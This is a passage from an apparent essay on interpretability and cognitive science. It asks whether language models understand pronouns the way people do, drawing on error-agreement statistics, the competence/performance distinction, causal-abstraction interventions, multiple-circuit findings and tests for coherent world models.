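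Ordinary items can't show this difference because the first guess is usually right. A better experiment would give people and models misleading items, record their first answers, and then let them reconsider without telling them which answers were wrong. If people correct most of their mistakes and a model corrects few, or changes as many right answers to wrong as wrong to right, then the model uses the same cue as people but lacks their fallback for when the cue misleads.

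Models that reason in writing before they answer can do something like rereading. GPT-4 got more of Yamakoshi and colleagues' pairs right when it reasoned step by step. A model such as BERT processes a sentence only once, so its errors don't show that today's systems have no fallback.

### Human-like errors

If a model makes the same mistakes as people, it is tempting to conclude that it works the same way. To measure this, researchers first have to allow for the agreement they would expect by chance. Suppose a person and a model each get 90 of 100 items right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81 items and both wrong on one, so they would agree on 82. If they in fact share five of their ten errors, they agree on 90. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, divides the extra agreement by the most there could be:

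kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean identical errors. We can't tell from 0.44 why the errors overlap, since some items may be hard for any method.

Training text is another possible reason for the match, since a model can learn people's preferences from what they write, whether or not it processes sentences as they do. If a shared mechanism would produce the pattern with probability 0.8 and training on human text would produce it with probability 0.7, the likelihood ratio is only 1.14. Most of the matches on implicit causality are roughly this weak as evidence for a shared mechanism.

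Errors that come from the limits of human memory or attention should be more telling. A writer normally knows whom "he" refers to, so a reader's momentary misreading leaves little trace in the text. If a model temporarily misread the same sentences as people and then recovered, imitation would be a less likely explanation. It would still be possible, because some slips, such as "the key to the cabinets are", do get into print. The evidence so far doesn't suggest a close match between models and people, because surprisal greatly underestimates how much people struggle with sentences like the one about feeding the lamb.

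### Knowledge that an answer may hide

Interpreting differences between people and models requires the same care. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, but they still drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

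Sometimes a difference in performance reflects a real difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but this might be only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, it was safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

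Firestone recommends putting human-like limits on machines, machine-like limits on people, and adapting the task to each. For pronouns, this could mean showing people a sentence briefly, with no chance to reread it, when comparing them with a single-pass model. It could also mean letting the model answer in several formats. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the extra demands of a task can mask what a model can do. Results from the four formats that Lam and colleagues tried disagreed badly.

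Millière notes that some linguists have used the distinction to dismiss language models as mere records of performance, which he considers premature. Defenders of the models could also use it to explain away every failure, by claiming that the model knows the answer but can't show it. That claim is just a guess unless whoever makes it identifies the obstacle and shows that removing it restores the right answers. Davis and van Schijndel did this for most of their Italian and Spanish models by briefly training them on sentences with the missing pronouns put in.

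### What interventions add

When two processes give the same answers on every test, researchers can't distinguish them by behaviour alone, but they can by intervening on the model, provided they say in advance what each process would do. The theory behind this is causal abstraction. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes it as the idea that a simpler causal model can faithfully represent the full one, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposes it as the foundation for research on the inner workings of models.

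For the phone call, the simple model could have three variables: the caller, the person called, and whether the ending describes the attempt or the response to it. The answer is the caller if the ending is "successful" and the person called if it is "available". The researcher looks for a part of the network that corresponds to each variable, swaps its value between two sentences, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the simple model predicts.

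Suppose a researcher finds a component that seems to encode who is being called. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", that person is George, who is also the second man named. In "Paul missed a call from George", it is Paul, although George is still named second. If the component does encode who is being called, copying its value from the second sentence into the first should change the model's answer for who "he" is from George to Paul. If the first sentence ends in "successful" instead of "available", the answer should stay Paul, because "he" then refers to the caller. If the component encodes only which name came second, copying its value would change neither answer. The model's answers to the original sentences alone can't distinguish these two possibilities.

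A successful swap shows that the simple model describes the network on the sentences tested, which have mostly come from narrow templates. A flexible enough search may also find a component that fits by accident, as the work on pronoun copying showed when the same model could be pushed towards two different pronouns. Researchers can guard against this by finding the component with one set of sentences and testing it on sentences with other verbs and structures. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers also want a full causal account from input to output, and that most early work doesn't provide one.

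### Several circuits for one behaviour

Another complication is that a model may contain more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the GPT-2 task in which John gives a drink to Mary. They treated the model as a network of over 32,000 links between components and trained a search to keep as few links as possible while the model still got the answer right. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its links.

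The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 links and shared only 96. With all other links switched off, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three links, and could find other good circuits after removing any one of the three. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task, and that researchers should stop presenting it as *the* mechanism.

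The result is a problem for anyone who wants to identify understanding with a particular set of heads, but it has limits. The two circuits share only 96 links, but that is about twice the 46 or so expected from two random selections of this size. When the researchers switched off the first circuit and left everything else on, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though nearly all of the second circuit was still there. Either the shared links matter a lot or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. A search that can switch thousands of links on and off may also find a solution that the full model doesn't normally use.

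Conversely, what looks like one circuit can have several explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that a head that copies names in this task can carry entirely different signals when the sentence template changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that averaging over many examples can merge several mechanisms into what looks like one circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports earlier work on very small networks in which a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Researchers could therefore agree on which heads link "available" to George and still disagree about whether those heads track the person called or the second name.

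None of this rules out a situation model, since two circuits could both use the information that George is the person called. Understanding depends on whether the model has that information in a form it can use generally, so testing for the information makes more sense than arguing over which heads carry it.

### Testing for the state of the scene

In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tested whether two transformers, BART and T5, keep track of a situation described in text. Some of their texts describe beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The texts don't state what each beaker contains at the end, so a reader has to work it out. Simple classifiers could often predict the final contents from the model's vectors. The researchers then combined vectors from two texts, each of which emptied a different beaker, and the model tended to continue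 as though both were empty. This comes much closer to testing for a situation model than any pronoun benchmark does, although the classifiers' predictions were far from perfect and the scenes were very simple.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether the states a model represents are consistent with one another. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models nearly always suggested legal turns. A model with a proper map should allow the same next turns after any two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination, and it should sometimes allow different turns after routes that end at different corners. The models often failed both checks. A street map reconstructed from their directions contained roads that don't exist, and their directions could fail badly when they were forced to take detours. In 2025, Vafa and others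 trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well but didn't recover Newton's law of gravity when they adapted it to predict forces.

These results show that a model can be nearly perfect at its training task and still lack a coherent account of the world behind it. They don't show that the model represents nothing, because coherence comes in degrees. People's mental maps also have missing streets and wrong angles, and many people who can catch a ball couldn't state a law of motion. The comparison with people therefore matters here as much as it does for pronouns.

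An equivalent test for pronouns would have to find a representation of who did what and show that the model uses it for more than resolving the pronoun. After "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", one can also ask whose phone rang, who has a missed call, and who might ring back later. The researcher would use other sentences to find the part of the representation that encodes the person called, then change its value from George to Paul. If the language model has a situation model, the answers to all of these questions, and to who was unavailable, should change from George to Paul. The answer to "Which man does the sentence name first?" should stay the same.

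If only the answer about the pronoun changed, the component would belong to a rule about pronouns, but if the answer about word order changed too, it would encode position or identity more broadly. Vafa's two checks would also apply. "George missed a call from Paul" and "Paul rang George, who didn't pick up" should lead to the same answers, while "George tried to call Paul" should lead to different ones. People should answer the same questions, since they may not be fully consistent either.

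To test for a world model, the experiment would have to cover more than phone calls. The same kind of component should work when Paul knocks on George's door or sends him a letter, and new facts should change the model's predictions sensibly. If an earlier sentence says that George was asleep, the model should predict that he will miss the call and the knock but find the letter in the morning.
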